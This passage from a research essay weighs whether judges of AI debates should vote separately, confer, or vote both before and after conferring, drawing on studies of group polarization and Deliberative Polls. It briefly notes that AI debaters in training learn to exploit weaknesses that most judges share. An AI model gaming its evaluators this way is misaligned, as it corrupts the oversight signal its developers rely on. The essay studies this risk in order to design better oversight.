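The group's average improved because people whose first estimates were accurate tended to revise them less, which drew the average toward them. In the example of the three judges who guessed 40, 60 and 80 percent, suppose the first two give the others' average a weight of 20 percent, while the third, who is furthest off, gives it 80 percent. Their estimates become 46, 60 and 56, and the panel's average moves from 60 to 54, closer to the true value of 50. If all three had given the others' average the same weight, the panel's average would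 have stayed at 60.

In the groups with one central person, the error of the group's average fell by 43 percent when that person's first estimate pulled the group toward the truth and rose by 19 percent when it pulled the group away from it. A panel with one judge who does most of the talking probably resembles these groups more than the equal ones.

Becker also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size. That seems a fair criticism of its null result, although equal connections don't guarantee an improvement. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed as well as on the shape of the network.

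Like-minded groups can benefit too, at least on matters of fact. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) asked people politically loaded questions, such as how much unemployment had changed under President Obama. They found that exchanging answers within a single party made people more accurate and brought the parties closer together. According to a University of Pennsylvania release, *Echo chambers may not be as dangerous as you think* (2019), individual beliefs became 35 percent more accurate.

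The groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs were just as one-sided, and they moved apart. But they were discussing what policy should be, while Becker, Porter and Centola's participants were estimating numbers and had a motive to get them right. Becker cautions that the result might not hold for groups who would rather stir up controversy than be accurate.

### When the answer is yes or no

These gains are all in numerical estimates, but a judge who names the winner of an AI debate gives a binary answer. For binary answers, the evidence favours separate votes. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, ran 60 trials, each with 20 people who decided whether a quantity was above or below a threshold. Participants voted alone, saw how the others had voted, and could then change their vote twice.

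Groups whose majority began on the right side gained 9.3 percentage points of accuracy on average, but groups whose majority began on the wrong side usually got worse, losing an average of 6.3 points. In one trial, a wrong majority grew from 53 percent to 74 percent. The average share of correct votes still rose by about two points across all trials, because more groups started right than wrong.

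This happens because people in a majority have little reason to change their votes. Suppose 60 percent of a large group votes yes, and in each round 30 percent of the minority and 5 percent of the majority switch. In the first round, twelve people in every hundred move to yes and three move to no, so the majority grows to 69 percent. It keeps growing until it reaches about 86 percent, when equal numbers switch each way. The majority grows like this whether or not yes is correct. In the experiment, people who began with the wrong answer were more likely to switch than people who began with the right one, 21 percent against 13, but the difference was too small to overturn wrong majorities.

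A group's vote can become less accurate even as its average opinion becomes more accurate. In data from the 2017 experiment, one group estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. Their average estimate rose from 435 to 466, closer to the truth. But the share who, going by their estimates, would have voted that the meal had fewer than 600 calories also rose, from 74 to 84 percent, because some people with estimates above 600 lowered them toward those of the rest of the group.

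Becker and colleagues therefore recommend that groups average numerical judgments instead of voting. If a group has to vote, they recommend that members vote independently. If discussion is unavoidable, they suggest that members share facts without saying which answer they favour. A panel could adopt that rule easily enough, although judges might find it hard to discuss a debate without revealing who they thought had won.

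The participants in these trials saw only votes, but judges who confer can also give reasons, so a minority that is right might win with a good argument. Becker and colleagues expect this to be the exception, partly because studies suggest that the initial majority usually prevails in juries too. They also reanalysed an experiment in which people could chat freely and found that majorities behaved much as they did without chat. Other researchers are more hopeful about discussion. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, for example, reports that groups become more accurate when they reason through a problem together.

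### How far the argument reaches contested values

The dispute over kidney sales involves many factual claims, and judges can be wrong about any of them. They can also misjudge the arguments. For example, a judge may take a debater's moving story about one patient as evidence of what usually happens.

Separate votes only partly protect a panel against that second kind of mistake, because all the judges read the same transcript. If the story misleads most of them, their errors are correlated before they confer, and r may be well above 0. Training makes this worse, because one judge's individual errors tend to cancel out over thousands of debates, but debaters learn to exploit a weakness that most judges share, since the same trick is rewarded every time.

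Conferring might help here, since a judge who saw through the story could warn the others. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* summarizes research showing that one person tends to be able to correct a mistaken majority when the members share a way to prove an answer right or wrong. A judge can use the transcript to prove that a debater contradicted an earlier statement, but can't prove how much liberty should count against the protection of the poor.

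"Error" has no clear meaning for the value judgment itself. In the formula, v measures how far judges stray from the correct answer, but a contested-value question has no correct answer. If a judge gives more weight to poor sellers because a colleague persuaded her, nobody can check whether she has copied a mistake. Becker and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that people agree on what matters and how much it is worth. Lorenz and colleagues presume that herding is even stronger on questions without a correct answer, but they tested only factual questions.

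A narrower version of the argument applies to values. A vote share measures how divided people are, and copying can distort that measure even when neither side is mistaken. Suppose a panel of nine would have split five to four, but two judges in the minority defer to the majority without being persuaded. The vote becomes seven to two. If the developer scores debaters by vote share, the winner receives 0.78 instead of 0.56, and the debaters are trained as if a close question were fairly settled.

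## For conferring, from the record of Deliberative Polls

Both arguments against conferring depend on the idea that judges' opinions before discussion are the ones to protect. James Fishkin and Robert Luskin, political scientists who have long worked together on Deliberative Polls, think such opinions are often a poor guide to what people want, because most people have thought little about most public issues. A survey on kidney sales would largely collect first impressions, and someone who later heard the best arguments on each side might well answer differently. Fishkin and Luskin think organized discussion brings people closer to what they would want after careful thought.

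*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* gives two reasons why first impressions are poor. One voter among millions has almost no influence, so learning about an issue is rarely worth the effort. Political scientists call the result rational ignorance. People also talk mostly to those who share their politics, so they may hold a firm opinion without having heard a serious argument against it. In a small group, each person's opinion counts for more, and the others expect reasons for it. If the organizers choose the members at random, some will probably disagree.

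Judges of an AI debate have already read a case for each side, so the argument for conferring must also show that reading is not enough. The same paper reports that people who received the information without the discussion changed their opinions little or not at all. Judges may likewise need to discuss a debate before its arguments affect them.

A newer experiment suggests that talking to an AI model can produce some of the effects of a Deliberative Poll. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) recruited 4,088 Americans, most of whom discussed policy proposals with a model for about ten minutes. The proposals came from four earlier Deliberative Polls, and opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in those polls. A control group that chatted with a model about travel showed no such pattern. The spread of opinion narrowed in the polls but not after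 the chats, so talking with other people may narrow the spread more than it changes the average. Judges who only read a transcript might change their opinions less, because reading is less active than chatting.

### How a Deliberative Poll works

The details vary, but a typical poll runs as follows:

1. A survey organization recruits a random sample of the public and asks for each person's opinions before anyone sees the briefing materials. The organizers pay participants and cover their travel, partly to attract people who would not normally give up a weekend for politics.
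2. Where possible, the organizers also recruit a control group, which answers the same questions at about the same times but receives no briefing and joins no discussion.
3. An advisory committee with differing views checks the briefing materials, which set out arguments for and against each proposal.
4. The organizers assign participants at random to small groups.
5. A moderator takes each group through the arguments on both sides, invites new ones and keeps their own opinion private.
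6. Each group agrees on questions for a plenary session, where experts who disagree with each other answer them. Small-group and plenary sessions alternate, usually over a long weekend.
7. Participants answer the original questionnaire again, in private.

Nobody asks the participants to agree, and the organizers discourage votes and shows of hands during the discussions. On kidney sales, a participant could say that payment would bring more donors forward, or that it would exploit the poor, without announcing which side they were on.

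The design resembles the two-ballot procedure, except that people first answer before the briefing, so the change in their answers combines the effects of information and discussion. If judges first vote after reading the AI debate, the change in their votes would show the effect of conferring alone, which might well be smaller. A panel that confers for ten minutes also deliberates much less than people who spend a weekend on the issues.

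### The record of 21 polls

*Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, is the largest test of whether these discussions polarize. It combines 21 Deliberative Polls: eleven in the United States, five in Britain, two across the European Union, and one each in China, Australia and Bulgaria. Sixteen took place face to face and five online. The 5,736 participants discussed 139 policy issues in 372 small groups of about 15 people each.

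Each group discussed about seven issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs. For each pair, Luskin and colleagues calculated homogenization, polarization and domination on the 0-to-1 scale used for the kidney panel. They measured domination separately for men, more educated people and people with higher incomes, and then for people with all three advantages.

| Measure | Average | Share of cases above zero |
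|---|---|---|
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Homogenization | +0.013 | 59.5% |
| Domination, across the four versions | −0.015 to +0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

Groups in these polls moderated slightly more often than they polarized. The average change would move a kidney panel from 0.60 to about 0.58, whereas a typical shift in the older laboratory experiments would move it to about 0.66. The average change is smaller than if five people in a group of twenty each moved 0.1 toward neutral. Opinions within groups also converged a little.

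The socially advantaged members did not pull groups toward their own views either. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved toward each other, and the advantaged generally moved slightly further. Luskin and colleagues also cite Alice Siu's earlier finding that advantaged and disadvantaged members spoke for about the same length of time.

People changed their opinions even though these averages are small. The average participant's answer on an issue changed by 0.203, about a fifth of the scale. Much of this movement cancelled out because people moved in opposite directions, but the average opinion on an issue still shifted by 0.092 one way or the other. Those shifts went toward the nearer extreme about as often as away from it, so average polarization was near zero.

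If panels behaved the same way, conferring could noticeably change the rating on a single debate without consistently exaggerating the panel's initial lean. That would reassure a developer worried about Sunstein's law, but one who needed a stable verdict on a particular question would still have to allow for a shift of about 0.09 that the panel's lean does little to predict.

### Social pressure or better reasons

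Luskin and colleagues also conclude that the near-zero averages are a sign of good deliberation. They distinguish two ways in which discussion changes opinions. In the first, which they call social dynamics, people seek approval, avoid disagreement and defer to the confident. This should make group members' opinions more alike, more extreme and closer to those of the advantaged members. In the second, weighing the merits, people consider the arguments with an open mind and move toward their full-consideration attitudes, the opinions they would hold with unlimited information and reflection.

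Weighing the merits can either moderate a group or polarize it. Suppose a kidney panel starts at 0.70 because supporters of legal sale have mostly heard from each other, and would settle at 0.60 on full consideration. Good discussion should then moderate it. If the panel instead starts at 0.55 because most members have never thought about the issue, and would settle at 0.70, good discussion should polarize it. Luskin and colleagues see no strong reason to think either situation is much more common, so they expect careful weighing to polarize groups about half the time and moderate them the other half, with perhaps a slight tilt toward moderation because politics has become more tribal. They found roughly this pattern.

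The pattern fits other explanations too. Social dynamics might move a typical group outward by 0.06 while the arguments move it inward by 0.08, for a net change of −0.02. The group would then be under as much social pressure as the laboratory groups, but this would not be visible in the average. Opposite effects could also cancel across groups. About 1,180 of the 2,601 cases did polarize, and we cannot tell from an average whether social pressure was the cause. Luskin and colleagues report that the scores cluster tightly around zero, which makes large hidden effects less likely, but the two mechanisms could still offset each other within a group.

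Part of the moderation may also come from imprecise answers, since people rarely answer a survey exactly the same way twice. If a group's first answers were high by chance, its second answers will tend to be lower, and the formula counts that drop as moderation if the first answers put the group above 0.5.

Comparing people's final opinions with their full-consideration attitudes would be more direct, but nobody can observe those attitudes. The inference to good deliberation therefore depends on the assumption about where opinions stood at the start. The finding that these groups did not systematically polarize holds without that assumption, and it is strong evidence against treating Sunstein's law as a rule for all discussion.

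Fishkin and Luskin have an interest in the method's success. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that the countries and topics are not a random selection, so the average might differ for other polls. But they have published their data, so others can check the calculations. Hewitt and colleagues, who work outside Fishkin's lab, reanalysed four large American polls held between 2019 and 2023 and found that the spread of opinion fell by 0.013 on the 0-to-1 scale. This equals the average homogenization in the 21 polls, although Hewitt and colleagues measured it across whole samples rather than within small groups.

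### America in One Room

America in One Room, the poll in which Democrats and Republicans moved closer together, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019, and all but three stayed to the end. They met in groups of about 13 to discuss 47 policy proposals, while a control group of 844 voters only answered the questionnaires.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* concentrates on the 26 most divisive proposals. For a proposal to qualify, at least 15 percent of each party had to hold the strongest possible opinion, with Democrats at one end of the scale and Republicans at the other. Most of those with an opinion in each party also had to be on the same side as the party's members at the extreme.

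Some opinions changed a great deal over the weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live legally in the United States fell from 79 to 40 percent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government-funded savings bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. The control group hardly changed. Compared with it, the parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 more divisive proposals, but on only five of the other 21.

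People who began at either end of the scale also moved closer to those at the opposite end on all 26 proposals. Someone who starts at 0 or 10 can only stay put or move inward, so some of this would happen without any discussion. But here too the participants changed significantly more than the control group.

These results concern the distance between parties, but the published party averages also allow a rough calculation of group polarization. For six of the proposals, converted to the 0-to-1 scale, the table shows the change in the gap between the parties and the polarization of their combined average. The combined average counts each party equally and leaves out independents. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

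| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Change in party gap | Polarization of combined average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect immigrants brought to the US as children | 0.87 → 0.93 | 0.46 → 0.61 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 0.72 → 0.86 | 0.42 → 0.62 | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Savings bond for every newborn | 0.68 → 0.35 | 0.27 → 0.14 | −0.20 | +0.23 |
| Admit fewer refugees | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.71 → 0.47 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
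| Minimum wage of $15 an hour | 0.83 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.26 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Green New Deal | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.35 → 0.30 | +0.04 | −0.03 |

On the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, both parties became more favourable and Republicans moved further. The parties ended closer together, but their combined average became more extreme. Across all 26 proposals, the combined average became more extreme on 17 and less extreme on nine, and mean polarization was about +0.02.

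That is weak support for Sunstein's law, because many of the combined averages began so close to neutral that including the independents could change which side they started on. The small groups may also have behaved differently from the whole sample. But if a panel of judges gave the same answers, its average rating would often become more extreme, even as its Democrats and Republicans came to agree more.

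Opinion also became more sympathetic to immigrants on all five of the divisive immigration proposals, so a critic might wonder whether the organizers had steered the discussion. More than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This is some evidence that the moderators were neutral, but participants might not have noticed a subtler imbalance in the briefing or the choice of experts. Opinion moved in a conservative direction on economic proposals, so a general liberal bias would not explain the results.

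Most of these changes faded. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers to the 26 proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average score fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen to 4.01 by July 2020. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79 and then fell to 4.34. When the researchers compared participants with the control group, the long-term effects on policy opinions seemed to disappear. About a year after the event, the two groups still differed in how they intended to vote and in how they voted.

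Fishkin and colleagues argue that this reversion does not matter when the purpose is to consult the public, because the organizers want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, people forget and return to their usual news and company. A developer would also collect a panel's verdict straight after conferring, so later reversion would not alter the training signal. But reversion makes the weekend opinions harder to interpret, because participants may have forgotten reasons they would still accept if reminded of them, or the group's influence may have worn off.

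### Recent polls, including several on AI

Fishkin's lab still runs these events. America in One Room: Pennsylvania took place in Philadelphia in June 2025, with 175 participants and a control group of 502, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025). Participants answered questions on 65 proposals, and the organizers announced that polarization had fallen. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that the discussion took place in a far more controlled environment than most voters encounter.

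Several recent polls have dealt with AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 on proposals in a Colorado law about automated decisions in areas such as employment, housing and health care. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. In another poll, in November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI* lists Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash as industry partners. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using them for medical or financial tasks, but became more open to it if, for example, the user had to approve the final action.

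A poll on AI glasses, also in November 2025, has more detailed results. Meta organized it with the lab, and 319 Americans took part. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that software moderated the small groups by managing the speaking queue, prompting quiet members and stepping in when someone was uncivil. Such software would make it cheaper to moderate thousands of panels. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Gelauff and colleagues in which, on several measures, participants rated discussions on the same platform as highly as those with human moderators. In the poll on AI glasses, however, 20 percent of participants agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

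Participants learned some basic facts. The share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI rose from 51 to 79 percent, and the share who knew what an AI hallucination was rose from 38 to 55 percent. They learned less about how AI systems work. For example, only 13 percent could say what kind of data language models use, about the same as before.

Participants' opinions mostly became stronger. On the 0-to-1 scale, support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules for AI glasses rose from 0.65 to 0.78. Support for having no rules in public places, already below the midpoint, fell from 0.42 to 0.32. The poll included 27 ratings of proposals about what the glasses should capture and who should decide how people use them. Twelve of the average ratings changed significantly, and ten of those moved further toward the side participants already favoured. Across all 27, mean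 polarization was about +0.02.

This looks like an example of Sunstein's law in a poll with balanced briefings, random groups and no requirement to agree. Another explanation, from Luskin and colleagues, is that few people had thought much about AI glasses, so their opinions may have started too close to neutral and become more definite as they learned. The before-and-after averages do not show which explanation is right.

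Part of the shift may also come from people who began without an opinion. On whether users should control what the glasses capture, the share who answered "don't know" or nothing fell from 10 to 2 percent, while support rose from 72.5 to 85.5 percent, so the final average includes people whom the first one left out. This effect would not arise among judges who have all read an AI debate and voted on it. The figures also cover the whole sample rather than each small group, and several of the 27 ratings repeat similar questions in different settings, so they are not 27 independent tests.

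At an earlier Meta forum, on chatbots in 2023, the views of people who had used ChatGPT and people who had not generally moved closer together (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024).

In all ten national samples from Meta's forums of 2023, 2024 and 2025, the share of participants who said AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after deliberation. The increases ranged from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. In the 2025 American sample, where fewer than half started out positive, the share rose from 38 to 47 percent. If discussion only strengthened whatever a majority already thought, the samples should not all have moved the same way. Something common to the events, such as the information they provided or the experience of using the platform, probably contributed. The change could reflect learning or the influence of an event that an AI company helped to organize.

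## For voting both before and after conferring

Judges can both vote separately and confer. Sunstein (2004), a prominent critic of group discussion, aims in *Group Judgments* to improve deliberation rather than abandon it. One of his proposed reforms would partly combine the two, by having members state their beliefs anonymously before discussion begins.

The two-ballot procedure adds a second private vote after the discussion. The first ballot records each judge's own view of the debate, the second also reflects anything the judges learned from one another, and the difference between the two shows how far conferring moved the verdict.

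A developer could run the procedure on several small panels that never meet:

1. Each judge reads the AI debate alone and privately rates the answer from 0 to 1.
2. The developer stores these ratings without showing them to the panel.
3. The judges confer in panels of three to five, with no duty to agree.
4. Each judge privately rates the answer again.
5. The developer averages the ratings across all the panels, separately for each ballot.

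Splitting twenty judges into four panels of five is safer than putting them all in one room, because a confident judge can then mislead only one panel. Using several panels also makes the difference between the ballots before and after conferring easier to interpret. Suppose conferring raises ratings by 0.05 on average, but the change varies between panels with a standard deviation of 0.10. A single panel's ratings could easily fall instead. Over 16 panels, the average change has a standard error of 0.025, so an effect of 0.05 would usually be visible. Some panels should also rate the answer twice without conferring, because people sometimes change their ratings on a second look.

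### Four groups against 1,400 people

The best-known evidence for combining small groups' answers comes from *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017), which reports an experiment with 5,180 audience members at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. Each person first answered eight general-knowledge questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five, and a sixth person wrote down the group's answers without joining in. The groups discussed four of the eight questions and had one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

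The main comparisons use the 280 groups of five (1,400 people) that gave complete answers. One group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of five people's first answers. But the average of three group answers was more accurate than the average of the same 15 people's first answers, and the average of four group answers had 49.2 percent less error than the average of all 1,400 first answers. UK AISI cites this experiment in its agenda as evidence that discussion can have an outsize effect on collective accuracy.

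Twenty people who confer could beat 1,400 who don't, because averaging more people does not remove an error that most of them share. Suppose 50 percent of kidney sellers later regret the sale, and judges working alone guess 70 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The expected squared error of an average of n guesses is 20² + 20²/n, which never falls below 400 however many judges the developer adds. Now suppose that panels of five, after conferring, guess 60 percent on average, with the same standard deviation. The expected squared error for an average of m panels is 10² + 20²/m. This is 500 for one panel, slightly worse than the 480 for five separate judges, but 200 for four panels, which is 20 people.

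The numbers above are invented, but the experiment showed both parts of this pattern. The groups' agreed answers were less biased than the average of their members' first answers. Discussion also brought the answers within each group closer together and moved the groups further apart, which Navajas and colleagues compare to group polarization. They therefore tried taking each revised answer from a different group, which gave 26 percent less error, on average, than taking the same number of revised answers from whole groups.

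Discussion seems to have caused the improvement, since a second attempt reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 percent on the four questions that the groups did not discuss. Averaging the second private answers was more accurate overall than averaging the groups' agreed answers, although this varied by question. That favours a private second ballot over a consensus rule.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated the experiment in text chatrooms with 125 groups of four, giving them five minutes per question. Even a single group's answer had about 39 percent less error than the average of its members' first answers. In a second experiment, they told half the groups to break each problem into smaller estimates and the other half to share and combine their first answers. The groups that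 broke the problem down were more accurate.

Similar instructions might have the judges of a debate on kidney sales discuss how many more donors would come forward, how sellers fare and whether poverty keeps the choice to sell from being free, before anyone mentions a rating. If the judges start by exchanging ratings, they may just settle on the average, which the developer could have calculated from the first ballot.

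These are strong results for numerical questions with correct answers. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to categorical answers. The evidence for conferring is weaker on yes-or-no questions.

### A two-ballot experiment on moral questions

The same research group later used almost the same design on questions without an answer key. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, analysed the ratings of 3,288 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. Participants heard four short stories, rated how acceptable the behaviour in each was from 0 to 10, and reported their confidence. Groups of three then discussed each story for up to two minutes. Groups that agreed wrote down a shared rating, and the rest wrote an X. Everyone then gave a second private rating.

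Depending on the story, between 34 and 56 percent of participants began at an extreme, either 0 or 10. Even so, about 73 percent of the second-ballot ratings came from groups that had agreed. The table converts the results to the 0-to-1 scale used for the kidney panel.

| Behaviour in the story | First ballot | Groups' agreed rating | Second ballot | Standard deviation, first → second ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
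| A case of incest | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 → 0.34 |
| Parents smother a crying baby to save the family from soldiers | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.37 → 0.35 |
| An abortion in the 20th week | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.39 → 0.42 |
| Researchers delete an AI that asks them not to | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.37 |

In all four cases, the agreed ratings were on average further from neutral than the private ratings people gave afterwards, though two of the differences are tiny. The two averages cover somewhat different people, because groups that failed to agree have no agreed rating. Still, a developer who recorded only the agreed ratings would have reported a firmer view on deleting the AI than participants gave in private. The overall spread of opinion widened slightly on three of the stories, so frequent agreement within groups did not bring the audience as a whole closer together.

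Group averages became more extreme in 41.1 percent of the discussions, became less extreme in 42.5 percent, and did not change in the rest. The average move toward neutral was 0.149, larger than the average move away from it, 0.111. Mean polarization was therefore about −0.02, almost the same as in the 21 Deliberative Polls, even though these groups had no briefing and only two minutes. Some of this moderation would probably have happened without discussion. In a control experiment, 98 students rated the stories twice without talking, and ratings that started below the midpoint rose by 0.027, while those that started above it fell by 0.015.

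The groups moved in both directions almost equally often, so a developer could not correct a panel's verdict by subtracting a standard amount for polarization. Comparing a panel's first ballot with its second shows which way that panel moved and how far.

Groups agreed more often when their first ratings were close together, when the members with the most extreme ratings were unsure of their views, and when the middle member was confident. Navajas and colleagues call confident middle members "confident grays" and suggest that they act as mediators. Of the participants who gave a rating of exactly 5, 29.4 percent reported a confidence of 8 or more out of 10, so a moderate view did not always mean indecision. The middle member's first rating also had the most influence on the group's shared rating.

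A mediator does not always produce moderation. If three kidney judges start at 0, 0.9 and 1.0, their average is 0.63, so an agreement near the middle judge's 0.9 would polarize the panel by more than 0.2. Among groups that reached agreement, lopsided ones moderated less often than evenly spread ones.

Participants also became more confident after conferring, by about 0.5 points out of 10 in groups that agreed and 0.2 in groups that did not. A developer who weights votes by confidence should probably use the confidence reported with the vote before conferring, since agreement can raise confidence without being evidence that anyone was right.

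### Delphi and estimate-talk-estimate

The Delphi method is an older way to let people learn from each other without open discussion. A coordinator collects private answers by questionnaire, sends everyone an anonymous summary, and asks for new answers, which may take several rounds. For numerical questions, the result is often the median of the final answers. A kidney judge might learn that the median rating is 0.6 and read the main reasons for higher and lower ratings, without knowing who gave them. Judges can't defer to a confident speaker or a professor, but they also can't ask follow-up questions in conversation.

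Rowe and Wright's *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* reviews experiments on Delphi's accuracy. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. They were more accurate than the plain average of separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, and the laboratory versions often differed from the original method. The review therefore supports structured exchange more than Delphi in particular.

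Estimate-talk-estimate replaces Delphi's written summary with a conversation. The Uncertainty Project's *Mini-Delphi Method* treats it as a small version of Delphi, and its steps follow the same order as the two-ballot procedure. *EFTE* (1985) describes a hybrid in which experts give estimates, see feedback on the group's estimates, talk and then estimate again. The method suits complex tasks on which social interaction causes few problems. On a contested-value question, the minority could learn from the first tally that it is outnumbered before anyone has given a reason, so a developer would do better to hide the tally until the second vote.

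Making individual estimates before conferring seems to matter a good deal. In an experiment by Minson and Mueller, pairs who talked without first giving individual answers were less accurate than the average of two people working independently. Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2017) found in *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* that discussion without prior estimates reduced accuracy on every type of task they tested, because pairs considered too narrow a range of answers.

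When people did estimate first, discussion helped on questions where answers could be wildly wrong, since one partner could catch the other's huge error. On questions with a naturally limited range, discussion did about as well as simple averaging. A rating from 0 to 1 has such a range, so the first ballot might protect a kidney panel from harm without making discussion much better than separate votes.

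### Whether a first vote hardens judges

Judges who have recorded a view may feel they have to defend it. A first ballot could therefore lead them to argue for fixed positions instead of discussing the debate openly, and the second ballot would then understate what they might have learned from conferring.

Such an effect, if it exists, is not strong enough to stop people from changing their minds. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) had 1,958 visitors to a French science festival write down an answer every minute. They worked alone for the first five answers and then talked to their neighbours. The share who answered correctly then rose from 12 to 84 percent on one logic problem and from 41 to 91 percent on another. Only two of the 13 groups that worked on these problems had a correct majority before the discussion, and all 13 had one afterwards.

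It is easier to give up a recorded view on a logic problem because someone can prove the answer. Mercier and Claidière also asked ethical questions, such as how much compensation someone should receive for losing a little finger at work, but they drew no strong conclusion. The 2019 experiment by Navajas and colleagues is more informative. Of the participants who had given extreme moral ratings, 45.5 percent changed their minds after discussion, compared with 12.8 percent of those who rated the stories twice without talking.

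Neither experiment rules out that answering first hardened some people's views, because everyone answered before talking. A direct test would randomly assign some kidney panels to vote before conferring and others to confer first, then compare their final votes. The research on pairs made a similar comparison for factual questions and found that making estimates before conferring improved accuracy, so any harm from commitment to those estimates was smaller than their benefit.

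A little commitment to a first rating may be useful, since it could help a judge in the minority hold out against a majority that has given no good reason to change it. Keeping first ratings private should limit any further commitment, because judges can then change their ratings without having to explain the change to the panel.

### What the second ballot costs

Most of the extra time goes to the discussion. Suppose a judge takes ten minutes to read an AI debate, one minute to vote and ten minutes to confer. Voting without conferring takes 11 minutes per judge, conferring and then voting once takes 21, and voting both before and after conferring takes 22. If the judges are going to confer anyway, the first ballot adds only about 5 percent to the time.

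However, five judges using the two-ballot procedure take as much time as ten judges voting separately. Conferring could be a good use of that time on numerical questions, because adding more separate judges does not correct an error they all share. On contested values, ten separate judges would give a less noisy estimate of what the public thinks after reading the debate.

The developer could also save time by using two ballots on only a random tenth of debates and separate votes on the rest. Average time per judge would then rise from 11 minutes to about 12. The sample would show whether conferring shifts verdicts in a consistent direction, but not how it would have changed the verdict in any debate outside the sample.

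### When the two ballots disagree

The developer needs to decide which ballot will count before seeing the votes. Otherwise they can pick whichever verdict they prefer. The table shows four possible rules applied to a panel of five, where the score of the debater for yes is the share of votes for yes.

| Votes for yes, first → second ballot | Score if the final ballot counts | Score if the ballots are averaged | New panel if the winner changes? | New panel if the share moves by 0.4 or more? |
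|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | No | Yes |
| 3 → 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 2 → 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes | Yes |

If only the final ballot counts, AI debaters learn to make points that judges will repeat to one another. A point might spread because anyone can check it in the transcript, or because it makes a good slogan. Under this rule, the training signal fully reflects what the judges learned by conferring, but also any polarization or copying.

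Averaging the ballots rewards a debater who can persuade both a lone reader and a group. It halves the effect of conferring, so a polarization of 0.06 adds only 0.03 to the score, but any real improvement is halved too. It can also turn a narrow reversal into a tie, as in the middle row.

A fresh panel can show whether a shift was peculiar to the first group of judges. If several panels from the same public move the same way, the cause is probably something in the debate or in the public's shared views. The rule for calling a new panel matters a lot, because one that requires a change of winner would not be triggered by the move from three votes to five, and one that requires a large shift would not be triggered by the reversal from three votes to two.

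A rule that orders a rehearing whenever the winner changes would also be triggered by chance when panels are close. If each of five judges has a 10 percent probability of switching for no particular reason, a three-to-two majority reverses about 22 percent of the time, and a unanimous panel does so less than 1 percent of the time. Most rehearings would therefore involve the most evenly divided questions. A debater who expects to lose would also gain from anything that makes the panel unstable, because a new panel offers a second chance. If the developer saves money by discarding these debates instead of rehearing them, the AI systems will get less training on the questions that divide people most.

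## What decides whether a group polarizes or moderates

A developer needs a second ballot more if conferring usually pushes panels to extremes. Sunstein's law predicts this, but groups moderated slightly in the 21 Deliberative Polls that Luskin and colleagues analysed. Experiments that vary only one feature of a discussion can help show which differences between those polls and the laboratory studies matter.

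### Like-minded and mixed groups

Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (*Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, 2013) tested like-minded groups under conditions closer to a Deliberative Poll than those of the Colorado experiment. They surveyed a random sample of adults around the Finnish city of Turku about immigration, set aside people near the middle, and divided the rest into restrictive and permissive camps.

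In spring 2012, 207 of these people came to a one-day event. The researchers randomly assigned members of each camp either to like-minded groups or to mixed groups of four restrictive and four permissive people. Everyone heard the same short factual briefing. The groups then met for four hours, including lunch, with a trained moderator and written rules about giving reasons and respecting other views. A control group of 369 people only answered the surveys.

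The table shows average opinions on the 0-to-1 scale, where 1 is the most permissive. The last column shows the change in opinion minus the change among people from the same camp in the control group. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Participants | Before | After | Change | Change beyond control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
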